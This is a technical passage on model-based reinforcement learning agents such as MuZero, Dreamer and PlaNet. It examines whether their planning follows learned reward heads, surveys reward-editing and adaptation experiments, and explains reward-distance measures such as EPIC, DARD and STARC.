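A small share of the score can still decide the move, because the planner only compares paths. Suppose moving right earns a reward of 1 on the third step, moving left earns nothing, and both paths reach states worth 100 after five steps. At a discount of 0.997, the right path scores about 99.5 and the left about 98.5. The value function supplies 99% of the winning score, but it adds the same amount to both paths, so the reward head decides the move. If the value function underestimates the state on the right by slightly more than one point, the agent goes left.

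In a task with a single reward that ends the episode, the reward head supplies a path's whole score if the search reaches the reward, and the value function supplies it if the reward is even one step beyond the search's reach. A tester should therefore measure, position by position, how often the predicted rewards change the ranking of moves, because their average share of the return is a poor guide to this.

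### Does AlphaZero pursue its reward?

Alignment researchers have argued about which component decides AlphaZero's actions. AlphaZero's search uses the exact rules of the game, so it gets the true result whenever it reaches the end of a game. Otherwise, it relies on a neural network's estimate of who will win.

Alex Turner argues that AlphaZero doesn't directly optimize its reward. Training fits an evaluator to the results of past games, and the search then builds on that evaluator. The system might therefore aim at something that correlated with winning in those games, such as capturing pieces. Turner would call reward the target if most of the optimization came from searching over explicit rewards. He thinks most of AlphaZero's optimization comes from the learned evaluator, and notes that the program plays extremely well without any search.

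Gwern Branwen answers that the network is only a cache of the search, and that adding a cache to a program doesn't change what the program computes. With enough time, the search would expand the entire game tree and score every ending with the true result, so the network's errors would no longer matter. If capturing a piece loses the game in some position, a deeper search reveals this. Gwern also points out that such programs give up pieces or territory to make the win safer when they are ahead and take big risks when they are behind, as one would expect if only the win counted, not the margin.

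Steven Byrnes argues that these agents plan toward the learned value function, since they use it to score nearly every future they imagine. Some people reply that the value function will converge on the reward, but Byrnes says this depends on the algorithm and the environment. He thinks nobody should assume convergence in a changing world where there are far too many actions to explore and some mistakes can't be undone.

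This disagreement is partly about words. Gwern describes what the search would do with unlimited time, while Turner and Byrnes describe what it does with the time it has. The difference is large in practice. With 30 legal moves per turn, which is fairly typical in chess, there are 900 possible sequences of two moves and 27,000 of three. A search of 800 simulations can look further ahead only by ignoring most moves, and in the middle of a game, nearly all the positions it scores are ones where the game isn't over.

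Gwern's observation about safe wins is good evidence that these programs don't simply count pieces. It is weaker evidence that the search is responsible, because a value function trained on wins and losses would also prefer a safe win to a large one.

### What deeper search converges on

The convergence argument also requires a true simulator, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that MuZero doesn't use one. If MuZero could search forever on an Atari game, it would expand the tree of its own learned model. The weight $\gamma^H$ on the final value would shrink toward zero, so, as Gwern says, the effect of errors in the value function would vanish. Errors in the reward head and the dynamics would still affect the search, which would converge on the best plan according to the model.

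In board games, MuZero has no trained reward head and its simulations can run past the end of the game, so every path ends in an estimate from the value function. A longer search averages more of these estimates but never replaces one with the game's true result.

Searching deeper can even make the agent perform worse. Suppose a real route earns a reward of 1 on its eighth step, but the model includes a nonexistent passage that earns 1 on the sixth. A five-step search reaches neither reward, so it relies on the value function. That function was trained partly on rewards from real play and may well send the agent along the real route. A six-step search finds the imaginary reward and sends the agent into the wall where the model predicted a passage.

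Experiments with changed dynamics show the same reversal. In *JEPA-TTT* (2026), a planner scores imagined paths with a reward head trained before deployment and then frozen. When the environment's dynamics changed, the old dynamics model predicted a higher return for the plan that did worse in reality, in the cases shown. Updating the dynamics model restored the right order. In *AdaJEPA*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) likewise updated a world model from each transition the agent observed, and planning success on goal-reaching tasks rose substantially with as little as one gradient step before each new plan. In *JEPA-TTT* the choice of plan changed while the reward head stayed the same, so a tester who edits a reward head needs to keep the dynamics fixed.

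### What search adds to a trained MuZero

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured how much MuZero depends on search in eight tasks. The tasks were two Atari games, a small maze game called Minipacman, Sokoban, 9×9 Go and the control of three simulated bodies. MuZero uses search to compute targets for the policy network, to choose moves during training and to choose moves after training. Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on and off and trained ten agents per task for each version.

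The table gives median scores on a scale where 0 is an untrained network and 100 is the full MuZero. When an agent did not search for its moves, it sampled them from the policy network. The last column is the difference between 100 and the column before it.

| Task | Search for targets only | Search for training moves only | Both, but no search after training | Added by search after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
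| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 | 67.4 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 | 5.2 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 | 12.3 |
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 | −0.3 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 | 7.5 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 | 3.2 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 | 11.9 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 | 44.5 |

A version that looked only one step ahead in training and never used search to choose its moves had a median score of 46.7. Using search only to compute training targets raised the median to 68.5, using it only to choose moves during training raised it to 66.7, and using it for both raised it to 90.3. Most of the benefit of search was therefore in the policy network by the end of training. In Hero, an agent's reward head, value function and search could all be removed at that point with almost no effect on its score.

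Agents did much worse without a final search in Acrobot and Go. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up and balance a double pendulum and rewards are sparse, they lost two thirds of their score. In Go, their win rate against a program of strong amateur level fell from 72% to 40%. Acrobot looks like the better test bed for the role of the reward model, since the original MuZero does not train a reward head in Go.

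Training the policy on searches only two steps deep gave reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go. With searches this shallow, distant rewards affect the policy's training targets almost entirely through the value function.

Hamrick and colleagues also varied the amount of search in trained agents, in every task except Go. The usual amount improved scores by 7.4 percentage points compared with no search. A search of 625 simulations, more than ten times the usual number in most tasks, scored 4.7 points below the usual amount. They then replaced the learned model with the true simulator, as Gwern's argument requires. With the simulator, larger searches helped a little, by a median of about 2 points. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled, but there the simulator gave the search information hidden from the player, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

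In unfamiliar Minipacman mazes, performance with the learned model dropped sharply beyond 125 simulations. With the true simulator, it still began to fall at 3,125. So even with exact rules, a longer search can do worse than a shorter one when the value function and policy prior are inaccurate in that situation. An agent needn't get steadily closer to maximizing the true reward as it searches longer, though this doesn't refute a claim about unlimited search.

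An experiment by Hamrick and colleagues also bears on Byrnes's view. They replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries all the moves at one depth before going deeper, ignores the policy prior and picks the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed, both with the learned model and with the true simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five steps of this search try each action once and pick the one with the highest value. This did much worse than the policy network alone, apparently because the value function was least accurate for moves that the policy rarely makes. MuZero would have played badly if it had simply maximized its learned values, so those values don't fully describe its objective either.

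He et al. saw a related effect in small agents. When the agents planned with the learned model, extra simulations did not quickly make up for removing the prior.

These results date from 2020 and cover one algorithm on tasks that mostly stay the same. Adding a loss that tied MuZero's latent states to real observations didn't change the overall pattern. Search seems to matter more in some later agents, such as TD-MPC2 and the small MuZero agents of He and colleagues, so testers would have to repeat the measurement for each agent they use.

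### Editing the reward head

Switching off the search shows whether a trained agent needs it. Because training fitted the reward head, the value function and the policy to the same task, this test can't show which of them would determine the action if they conflicted. A tester can check that more directly by editing or replacing the reward head, leaving every other weight unchanged, and seeing whether behavior follows the new predictions. The tester should also make an edit of similar size that ought not to change the best plan, to rule out that any disturbance would alter the agent's behavior.

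Suppose an agent stands midway between two exits, each three moves away. Training taught it that the left exit pays 4 and the right exit pays 2, and each exit ends the episode. The tester now lowers the predicted reward of the left exit to 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a three-step search reaches both rewards:

$$G_{\text{left}} = 0.9^2 \times 1 = 0.81, \qquad G_{\text{right}} = 0.9^2 \times 2 = 1.62.$$

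The agent goes right, as the edited reward implies. A two-step search stops one move short of the exits and uses the old values, which are still 4 and 2:

$$G_{\text{left}} = 0.9^2 \times 4 = 3.24, \qquad G_{\text{right}} = 0.9^2 \times 2 = 1.62.$$

This agent keeps going left because its search never uses the edited reward head and its value function still reflects the old task.

The policy prior can also block the change. Suppose the prior gives the left move a probability of 95%, and the left move has a rescaled return of 0.5. MuZero's search counts the return of an untried move as 0, so it doesn't try the right move until that move's exploration bonus is large enough. By the selection formula in the MuZero section, that takes 98 visits to the left move. An Atari search of 50 simulations would never try the right move unless the designers added random noise to the prior.

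An edit can therefore fail for several reasons, and which ones apply depends on the architecture. The table shows the expected results of editing only the reward.

| Agent | Expected effect on behavior |
|---|---|
| Value iteration network | Immediate, because the planner computes its values afresh from the reward map before every move |
| PlaNet | Immediate for rewards within its planning horizon, since it has no value function or policy network |
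| MuZero on Atari, TD-MPC2 | Uncertain: the search has to reach the edited reward, and the old values and policy prior pull the other way |
| DreamerV3 | None until the actor trains again, because the actor plays without search |

DreamerV3 can serve as a control here. If its behavior changed when testers edited only its reward head, they would know that the edit had disturbed something else.

### When the environment's reward changes

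Researchers who study adaptation have run a close relative of this test. They change the reward in the environment and let the agent learn about it in one place only. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, based their version on experiments that neuroscientists use to detect planning in people and animals. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation, and the test has three phases:

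1. The agent learns a task with two end points. Reaching T1 pays 4 and reaching T2 pays 2, so from most places it should head for T1.
2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent now starts every episode in a zone around T1 that it cannot leave, so it sees the new reward but nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. The agent trains everywhere again, and the experimenters measure how soon it heads for T2 when they start it in the middle.

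An agent that plans with an up-to-date model should go to T2 from the start of the third phase. The LoCA regret is the amount of further training an agent needs, weighted by the share of test episodes in which it fails to reach T2. In a small grid, an agent that learned a model and ran full value iteration had a regret of 0. Another agent learned its model in the same way but updated the value of only its current state, and its regret was about 1,700 training steps. Everything else was the same, so stale values must account for the delay. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, had a regret of about 39,500.

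Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. MuZero adapted better than a model-free agent but worse than an ideal planner. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) attributes this partly to the value function. MuZero computes value targets only for states in the episodes it plays, so new information about T1 doesn't reach the values of distant states it hasn't revisited.

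Wan and colleagues also found that a model can encode the old policy. They built an agent whose model predicts where it will be two steps later, given only its first action. The second action comes from the agent's usual policy, so in places the agent doesn't revisit, the model keeps predicting moves toward T1. This agent, and one that updated only current values, mostly wandered back and forth in the second phase and earned nothing, while a model-free agent kept walking to T1 and earned 1. The two planners failed because their values and models were out of date, though an observer might have thought they had lost interest in both rewards.

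PlaNet and DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, failed a version of the test in which a two-jointed arm has to reach one of two targets. PlaNet has no value function or policy, so stale values can't explain its failure. Wan and colleagues plotted the rewards that the DreamerV2 agents predicted across the arm's positions and traced the failure to the reward head, with similar results for PlaNet. When the agents kept all their old recordings, the reward head kept overestimating the reward at T1. When the recordings were cleared, the head learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. The reward head was wrong in both cases, so the agents' behavior is no evidence that they would ignore a correct one.

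Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) repaired the reward head by changing which recordings the agent keeps (*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*). When a new recording comes in, the agent discards the oldest ones from nearby states and keeps those from elsewhere. They measured nearness with a network trained to place two states close together if one action leads from one to the other. The old rewards at T1 then disappeared quickly from the training data, while the recordings of T2 stayed. PlaNet and DreamerV2 both adapted substantially better with this change.

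*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports the same failure in standard PlaNet and Dreamer agents but repairs it differently, by using separate models for different parts of the environment. The repaired agent predicted about 1 at T1 and about 2 at T2 and performed almost as well as an optimal agent.

In these experiments, the agents' behavior followed the reward head when its predictions were right and failed when they were wrong. During the second phase, the agents saw no real rewards outside the zone around T1, so any new behavior elsewhere had to come through the learned model. Together, these findings are fairly strong evidence that predicted rewards direct the agents' behavior. In PlaNet, they do so as the agent chooses each action. DreamerV2 kept training its actor and critic in imagination throughout the phase, so its result shows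 only that changing the reward head can change the policy.

### Agents that get their reward after training

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, supplied the reward only after the world model had finished learning. Their agent, Plan2Explore, first explores without any task. It has five networks that each predict the next image's encoding, and it earns an internal reward for reaching situations where they disagree:

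$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(\mu_k - \mu'\big)^2.$$

Here $K = 5$, $\mu_k$ is one network's prediction and $\mu'$ is the average. The networks' predictions differ in unfamiliar situations and converge as the agent collects data, so the reward for visiting a place shrinks.

The experimenters then provide a reward function, such as one for walking or doing a flip. The agent uses it to label its old recordings, fits a new reward head to the labels and trains a new actor and critic in imagination. On 20 control tasks, agents that had never collected an episode for the task performed almost as well as Dreamer agents that had received the task's reward throughout.

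The same world model can thus support quite different behavior depending on which reward head a designer attaches to it. But Plan2Explore also replaces the value function and the policy, so it doesn't produce the conflict that the editing test is meant to create. We therefore can't infer from its success what a finished agent would do if only its reward head changed.

### Retargeting a search

One alignment proposal depends on which component decides the action. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth suggests that people with good enough interpretability tools could align an AI by finding its internal search process and its concept of what they want, then making that concept the target of the search. He says this would eliminate the inner alignment problem but leave outer alignment unsolved. The plan assumes that the AI has a search process whose target can be changed,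 and that it represents the desired target in a form people can find. Wentworth doesn't consider the plan robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

In the discussion of the proposal, Rohin Shah objects that changing the target may not be enough. The A* algorithm, for example, decides which paths to try first using a heuristic that estimates the remaining distance to the goal, so anyone who changes the goal must also change the heuristic. If an AI has only ever searched for one thing, Shah sees no reason why training wouldn't fill it with shortcuts specific to that thing. Another commenter gives the example of the chess program Stockfish. Its rules of thumb and endgame tables are about winning, and most would be useless for keeping as many pawns as possible.

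Wentworth replies that a system can generate heuristics for new goals. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, a usable estimate for any destination. He expects advanced AIs to call a general search process repeatedly on new subproblems. Someone retargeting such an AI would change the goal of only the outermost call. Shah finds this design plausible but expects real systems to depend more on skills tuned to their training.

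With a built-in planner, testers already know where the search is and where its target enters, so they can study Shah's objection without first having to find either. PlaNet has no learned heuristics to replace, and a value iteration network recomputes its values from whatever reward map it receives. Retargeting either should require little more than a new reward. MuZero's value function and policy prior are heuristics for the old task, much as Shah describes. Unguided search performed terribly in Hamrick and colleagues' experiments, even with exact rules, so removing these heuristics isn't a solution. Training new ones in imagination, as Sekar and colleagues did, is more promising if the world model is accurate wherever the new goal takes the agent.

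## How to measure the distance between a learned reward and the environment's reward

Before using a reward head as an answer key, a tester should know how far its predictions are from the environment's reward. The obvious measure is the average difference between predicted and real rewards as the agent runs. This is a sensible start, but it doesn't show how much the errors harm the agent's behavior, which can be ruined by a tiny error or unharmed by a large one.

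### A large error that changes nothing

Take a corridor with a start cell, a middle cell and a goal that ends the episode. The agent can move forward or back, and moving back from the start leaves it in place. The table lists the reward for each move under the environment's reward function and under a very different one.

| Move | Environment's reward | Other reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to start | 0 | −0.5 |
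| Start to middle | 0 | 4 |
| Middle to start | 0 | −5.5 |
| Middle to goal | 1 | −9 |

The other reward differs from the environment's on every move, by 5 on average, and is lowest on the move into the goal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, walking straight to the goal returns 0.9 under the environment's reward and $4 - 0.9 \times 9 = -4.1$ under the other. Staying at the start forever returns 0 under the environment's reward and −5 under the other. The best route is the same under both, because every route from the start returns exactly 5 less under the other reward.

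This is an example of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and set

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In the corridor, the potentials are 5, 10 and 0. The agent gains a cell's potential on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving, so over a whole episode only the potential of the first cell remains. The agent's actions don't affect where it starts, so shaping can't change which policy is best. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number can't either.

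Their paper also shows that any other change may lead to a worse policy in some environment. Designers often add bonuses to speed up learning, and some well-known bugs come from bonuses that aren't based on a potential. For example, if the agent got a reward of 4 for moving to the middle cell and no penalty for moving back, it would go back and forth between the two cells and never finish.

### A tiny error that misses the goal

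A 10×10 grid with four moves per square has about 400 possible moves. If the goal is in a corner and reaching it gives a reward of 1, only two of those moves are rewarded. A reward head that always predicts 0 has an average error of about 0.005, but every policy is equally good under its predictions. The DreamerV3 reward heads that missed sparse rewards were close to this case.

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) designed a maze reward called "Mirage" that matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Measuring prediction errors along the normal route would therefore have found none. Yet agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

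One could instead train a new agent on the learned reward and score it by the environment's reward. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and point out that it takes a lot of compute and can make the learned reward look worse or better than it is. If the new agent does badly, the cause may be its training rather than the learned reward. The agent may also do well even though the learned reward is wrong. Suppose the environment's reward ranks three places A, B, C from best to worst, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on either reward goes to A, so the mistake appears only when something blocks the way to A and the agent trained on the learned reward goes to C instead of B.

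### Which rewards the training data can tell apart

Some differences between rewards cannot be detected from any amount of training data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what remains undetermined about the reward given unlimited data of several kinds.

If an action can lead to several states at random, one can redistribute the reward by raising it for one outcome and lowering it for another so that the average stays the same.

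| Data | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| The $Q$ values of a policy | Redistribution |
| The choices of an expert who picks actions at random, with odds that grow exponentially with their advantage | Redistribution and shaping |
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| The returns of whole episodes | Shaping that gives the first state a potential of 0, and rewards on moves that no episode can contain |
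| Noisy comparisons between stretches of behavior | Only rewards on impossible moves |

(Noisy comparisons beat perfect ones, because the error rate reveals how much better one stretch is than another.)

Imitation-trained value iteration networks are closest to the third row, which leaves the learned reward the most freedom. In practice it has even more, because the expert shows only some of the best moves and the network also learns its own transitions. TreeQN without its reward loss is closest to the first row. Reward heads get a label for every recorded step, which settles shaping and scale on those steps but provides no information about other steps. A tester should therefore look mainly for shaping in a latent reward map and for gaps in coverage in a reward head.

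Redistribution becomes a problem when the environment changes. Suppose a lever leads with equal probability to a red room that pays 0 or a blue room that pays 2. A learned reward of 2 for red and 0 for blue has the same average, so it produces the same $Q$ values. If the lever later always leads to the red room, the true reward is 0 and the learned one is 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transitions have changed, redistribution can give the learned reward any average. MuZero's reward head takes only a latent state and an action as input, so it would learn the average of 1 and keep predicting it after the change. Dreamer's reward head predicts reward from the room the agent arrives in, so with enough labels it should learn both rewards correctly.

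### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance that is zero for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The tester chooses a set of transitions to compare, called the coverage distribution, and also distributions from which to draw random states and actions. The calculation then has three steps:

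1. For each transition from $s$ to $s'$, find $M(s)$, the average reward for jumping from $s$ to a random state by a random action. Find $M(s')$ in the same way, and also $\bar M$, the average reward for jumping between two random states.
2. Use these averages to put the reward into a standard form:
$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma M(s') - M(s) - \gamma \bar M.$$
3. Do the same for the other reward function, compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over the coverage distribution, and convert it to a distance:
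$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}.$$

Raising the potential of $s$ lowers the reward for this transition and the average reward for leaving $s$ by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the shaping. The correlation then removes differences of scale. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

To apply this to the corridor, we need rewards for moves that the corridor doesn't allow. Say the environment would pay 1 for a direct jump from the start to the goal and 0 for staying in the middle or leaving the goal, and shape these rewards like the others. If all three cells are equally likely, the other reward's −9 for entering the goal becomes

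$$-9 + 4.05 + 5.17 + 0.25 \approx 0.47.$$

The environment's reward of 1 also becomes 0.47. The remaining three moves become −0.23 under both rewards, so the distance is 0.

EPIC comes with a bound on regret, the return an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the best policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, and $G_A$ is the return under $R_A$, then

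$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

$K$ is large if the coverage distribution gives little weight to transitions that either policy makes. The bound holds for any transition dynamics, but it's very loose. On a 10×10 grid with four actions, uniform coverage and $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor multiplying $\lVert R_A\rVert_2\, D_{\text{EPIC}}$ can reach 64 million. The bound guarantees that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but it gives almost no information about regret at a distance of 0.1.

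In the maze experiments, a reward model trained on reward labels had a distance of 0.036 from the true reward, and agents trained on it did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. A model inferred from demonstrations had a distance of 0.572, and its agents did badly. But Mirage had a distance of only 0.017 when the transitions came from random play, lower than the label-trained model's. With transitions from an expert, its distance was practically zero. Its distance was large, at 0.397, only when the transitions came from a mixture of expert and random play that got round the wall and then wandered.

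When episodes can end, adding a constant to every reward can change which behavior is best. If we add 1 to every reward in the corridor, the two-move route to the goal returns 2.8, while staying at the start forever returns 10. EPIC ignores the added constant unless the tester includes the finished episode as a state whose reward stays 0 under both reward functions.

### DARD: ask only about moves that can happen

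EPIC averages over jumps between arbitrary states so that its result holds for any transitions. This is a problem for a learned reward, because the network was never trained on such jumps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room, for which the predicted reward is likely to be arbitrary.

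Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws the comparison states from a transition model. Let $M_T(s)$ be the average reward for taking a random action in $s$ and landing where the model predicts. The standard form becomes

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma M_T(s') - M_T(s) - \gamma \bar M_T(s,s').$$

Here $\bar M_T(s,s')$ is the average reward for jumping from a state one step after $s$ to a state one step after $s'$. Those two states are close together, though they may not be neighbors. The last calculation is the same correlation as in EPIC.

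Wulfe and colleagues tested EPIC and DARD on a simulated robot arm. Agents trained on a reward model fitted to labels had an average return of 82.3, and agents trained on a model fitted to preferences had 32.8. With transitions from random play, EPIC wrongly placed the preference-fitted model slightly closer to the true reward (0.165 against 0.182), while DARD placed it farther away (0.064 against 0.050). DARD gave similar results in most cases when the researchers replaced the true transitions with a learned model. One could therefore compute DARD with an agent's own world model, but if that model is wrong, two different rewards may look alike.

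DARD works poorly where all nearby moves earn almost the same reward, as in robot tasks with short time steps, because noise in the reward model then hides the differences. Wulfe and colleagues also do not prove a bound on regret.

### STARC: bounds in both directions

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that neither distance is reliably small when regret is small. DARD can still depend on impossible moves, and EPIC's bound compares the lost return with the size of the reward function rather than with the range of returns an agent could achieve. They propose a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which remove redistribution as well as shaping. The most practical version works as follows:

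1. Fix any policy $\pi$, such as random play, and compute its value function under each reward.
2. Put each reward into the form $c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb E\,[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S')] - V^\pi(s)$.
3. Divide each result by its overall size, then measure the distance between the two.

The expression in the middle step is the advantage of action $a$, or how much better it is than what $\pi$ does on average. In the corridor with random play, the advantages of moving back and forward are −0.06 and 0.06 from the start, and −0.21 and 0.21 from the middle cell. Both rewards give the same advantages, and this time we didn't need to invent rewards for impossible moves.

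A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in the given environment. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards, and $R_2$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\; d(R_1,R_2)$$

for some constant $U$. There is also a matching lower bound: for some pair of policies, the loss is at least a fixed multiple of the same quantity. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Any other distance with both properties can differ from STARC only by bounded factors.

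These proofs require finitely many states and actions. On about 49,000 pairs of rewards in small random MDPs, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. For a robot arm with continuous states, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the real distance is 0. Their estimates of the distance from the true reward were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated true reward, so the ranking was right, but a tester couldn't have used the estimates to declare two rewards equivalent.

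Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, add that computing value functions can take nearly as much computation as training a policy, the step these distances were supposed to avoid. They also criticize EPIC and DARD for relying on transitions that the sample may not contain. For example, an agent that moves between neighboring squares of a 10×10 grid makes fewer than 400 different transitions, out of at least 10,000 pairs of squares. Their own distance, SRRD, adds further averages to the standard form to handle samples with missing transitions.

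Testers don't always need such a strict comparison. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) ranks measures by strictness. The weakest checks only whether the best action under the learned reward also does well under the true one, and the strongest compares all the reward values. STARC seems the best choice for a latent reward map, because the map's values have no fixed units. The labels already fix the units of a reward head, so the tester can start with plain prediction error on data with broad coverage, then use STARC to find out whether the errors matter.

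### Pairing latent states with real ones

All these distances compare functions that take the same inputs. The environment's reward is a function of real states, while MuZero and Dreamer predict rewards from latent states. To bring them together, a tester can use the agent's own encoder:

1. Play in a simulator and save its full state at each step, along with the screen, the action and the reward.
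2. Run the encoder on the screens up to that point to get the latent state.
3. Query the reward head. For MuZero, this means entering the latent state and the action. For Dreamer, it means encoding the next screen as well, because the head scores the state in which the agent arrives.
4. Store the prediction next to the environment's reward.

The tester can also restore a saved state and try actions that the agent would never take, which provides the transitions that DARD and STARC need. To estimate the values for STARC, the tester only needs to play at random from each saved state and add up the real and predicted rewards separately.

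EPIC is poorly suited to these agents because it needs rewards for arbitrary pairs of states, including pairs that no single action connects. MuZero's reward head doesn't take the next state as an input, so a tester can't use it to score a jump across the maze. With Dreamer, a tester could combine the recurrent state from one place with the image from another, but the network wasn't trained on such combinations.

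One real state can also correspond to many latent states, because Dreamer's latent state includes its memory and MuZero's depends on the last 32 frames in Atari. If the predicted rewards for those latent states differ, the tester should report the spread as well as the average, since the agent may value the same state differently depending on how it got there. Two real states can also look the same to the agent but give different rewards. The best possible prediction is then an average, and the remaining error comes from what the agent can't observe.

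The distance is harder to measure for latent states that the agent reaches only in imagination. After several imagined steps, the world model may produce a vector that the encoder would not produce from any real screen, such as the blend of a good and a bad outcome described in the MuZero section. The environment has no reward for such a state, so there is no true value to compare with the predicted reward.

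A tester could match a latent state to the nearest encoded real state, but states that are close in latent space may not represent similar situations. The tester could also take the same actions in the simulator and compare the rewards, as He and colleagues did for MuZero, but the measured difference would then combine reward errors with dynamics errors.

### Separating reward errors from dynamics errors

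One way to separate them is to plan with every combination of true and learned parts. What follows is a proposed design, not an established test. The tester gives the same planner either the true or the learned reward, and either the true or the learned dynamics. The agent then carries out each plan in the real environment, and the tester records the environment return. Invented results might look like this:

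| | True dynamics | Learned dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 100 | 60 |
| Learned reward | 90 | 20 |

The agent gets a return of 20 when it plans with its own model. Correcting only the dynamics raises the return to 90, and correcting only the reward raises it to 60, so the dynamics error lowers the return more. The errors also compound. The reward error alone lowers the return by 10 and the dynamics error alone lowers it by 40, but together they lower it by 80. This could happen if the faulty dynamics lead the planner to imagined states where the reward head predicts far too much reward.

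Errors in the learned reward and the learned transitions can also cancel, as when a value iteration network's low rewards for walls make up for its faulty transitions. Replacing only the learned reward with the true one may then make the agent do worse, and a tester might conclude that the learned reward was better than the true one. The test therefore needs all four combinations of learned or true reward with learned or true transitions.

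Hamrick et al. and He et al. compared planning in MuZero's learned model with planning in the true environment. That comparison changes the reward and the dynamics together, so it covers only two cells of the table, the one where both are learned and the one where both are true.

The learned reward is easy to combine with the true dynamics because the simulator supplies the next screen, the encoder processes it and the reward head scores the result. The true reward is harder to combine with the learned dynamics because it isn't defined on latent states. In a maze, the tester could train a small network to predict the agent's position from the latent state, then look up the reward for that position. Taking the reward from a simulator run with the same actions would be a mistake, because that reward would depend on the true dynamics instead of the learned ones.

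The planner should not use a value function or policy prior from the original agent, since both reflect the original combination of reward and dynamics. PlaNet's planner uses neither. With Dreamer, the tester would have to train a new actor and critic for each combination, and differences between training runs could obscure the result. The rollout method misses some reward errors, and so does this test, which can't detect an error that affects none of the four plans.

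### Reading the reward network

A distance measures how wrong a reward head is but doesn't show what it responds to. Testers can query the head as often as they like, but it's a neural network like the rest of the agent, so its rule isn't written down.

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) studied networks trained on reward labels, much as a reward head is. In one task, an agent on a small grid earned 1 for covering a goal block, which appeared in one of two corners. The network received the screens from before and after each move. Saliency maps, which measure how strongly each pixel affects the output, showed that the earlier screen had almost no effect. The environment's rule uses that screen to find the goal, so the network must have used a different rule.

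The researchers guessed that the network checked only whether a goal block was visible after the move, since the agent hides the block by covering it. They tested this on made-up screens that never occur in the task. With no goal block anywhere, the network predicted a reward of about 1. With two blocks, one of them covered by the agent, it predicted about 0 instead of 1. With many blocks, the prediction was strongly negative.

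This network had learned to predict reward when no goal was in sight, rather than when the agent was at the goal, and its predictions in training were nearly perfect. It resembles the red-door example from the first section, except that here we know which rule was learned. Surprisingly, agents trained on its predictions did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even in a version with two goals, where the predictions were far off. Michaud and colleagues point out that the network would fail badly if the environment contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

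They found another shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the network relied mostly on the score display. The displayed score changes as soon as the player earns a point, so the network can detect a reward without learning how the game works. When they removed the display, the predictions became much noisier. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to help, and the network relied on the ball instead. Testers who use Atari agents should therefore hide the score before training, or they may get a reward head that predicts reward from the score display.

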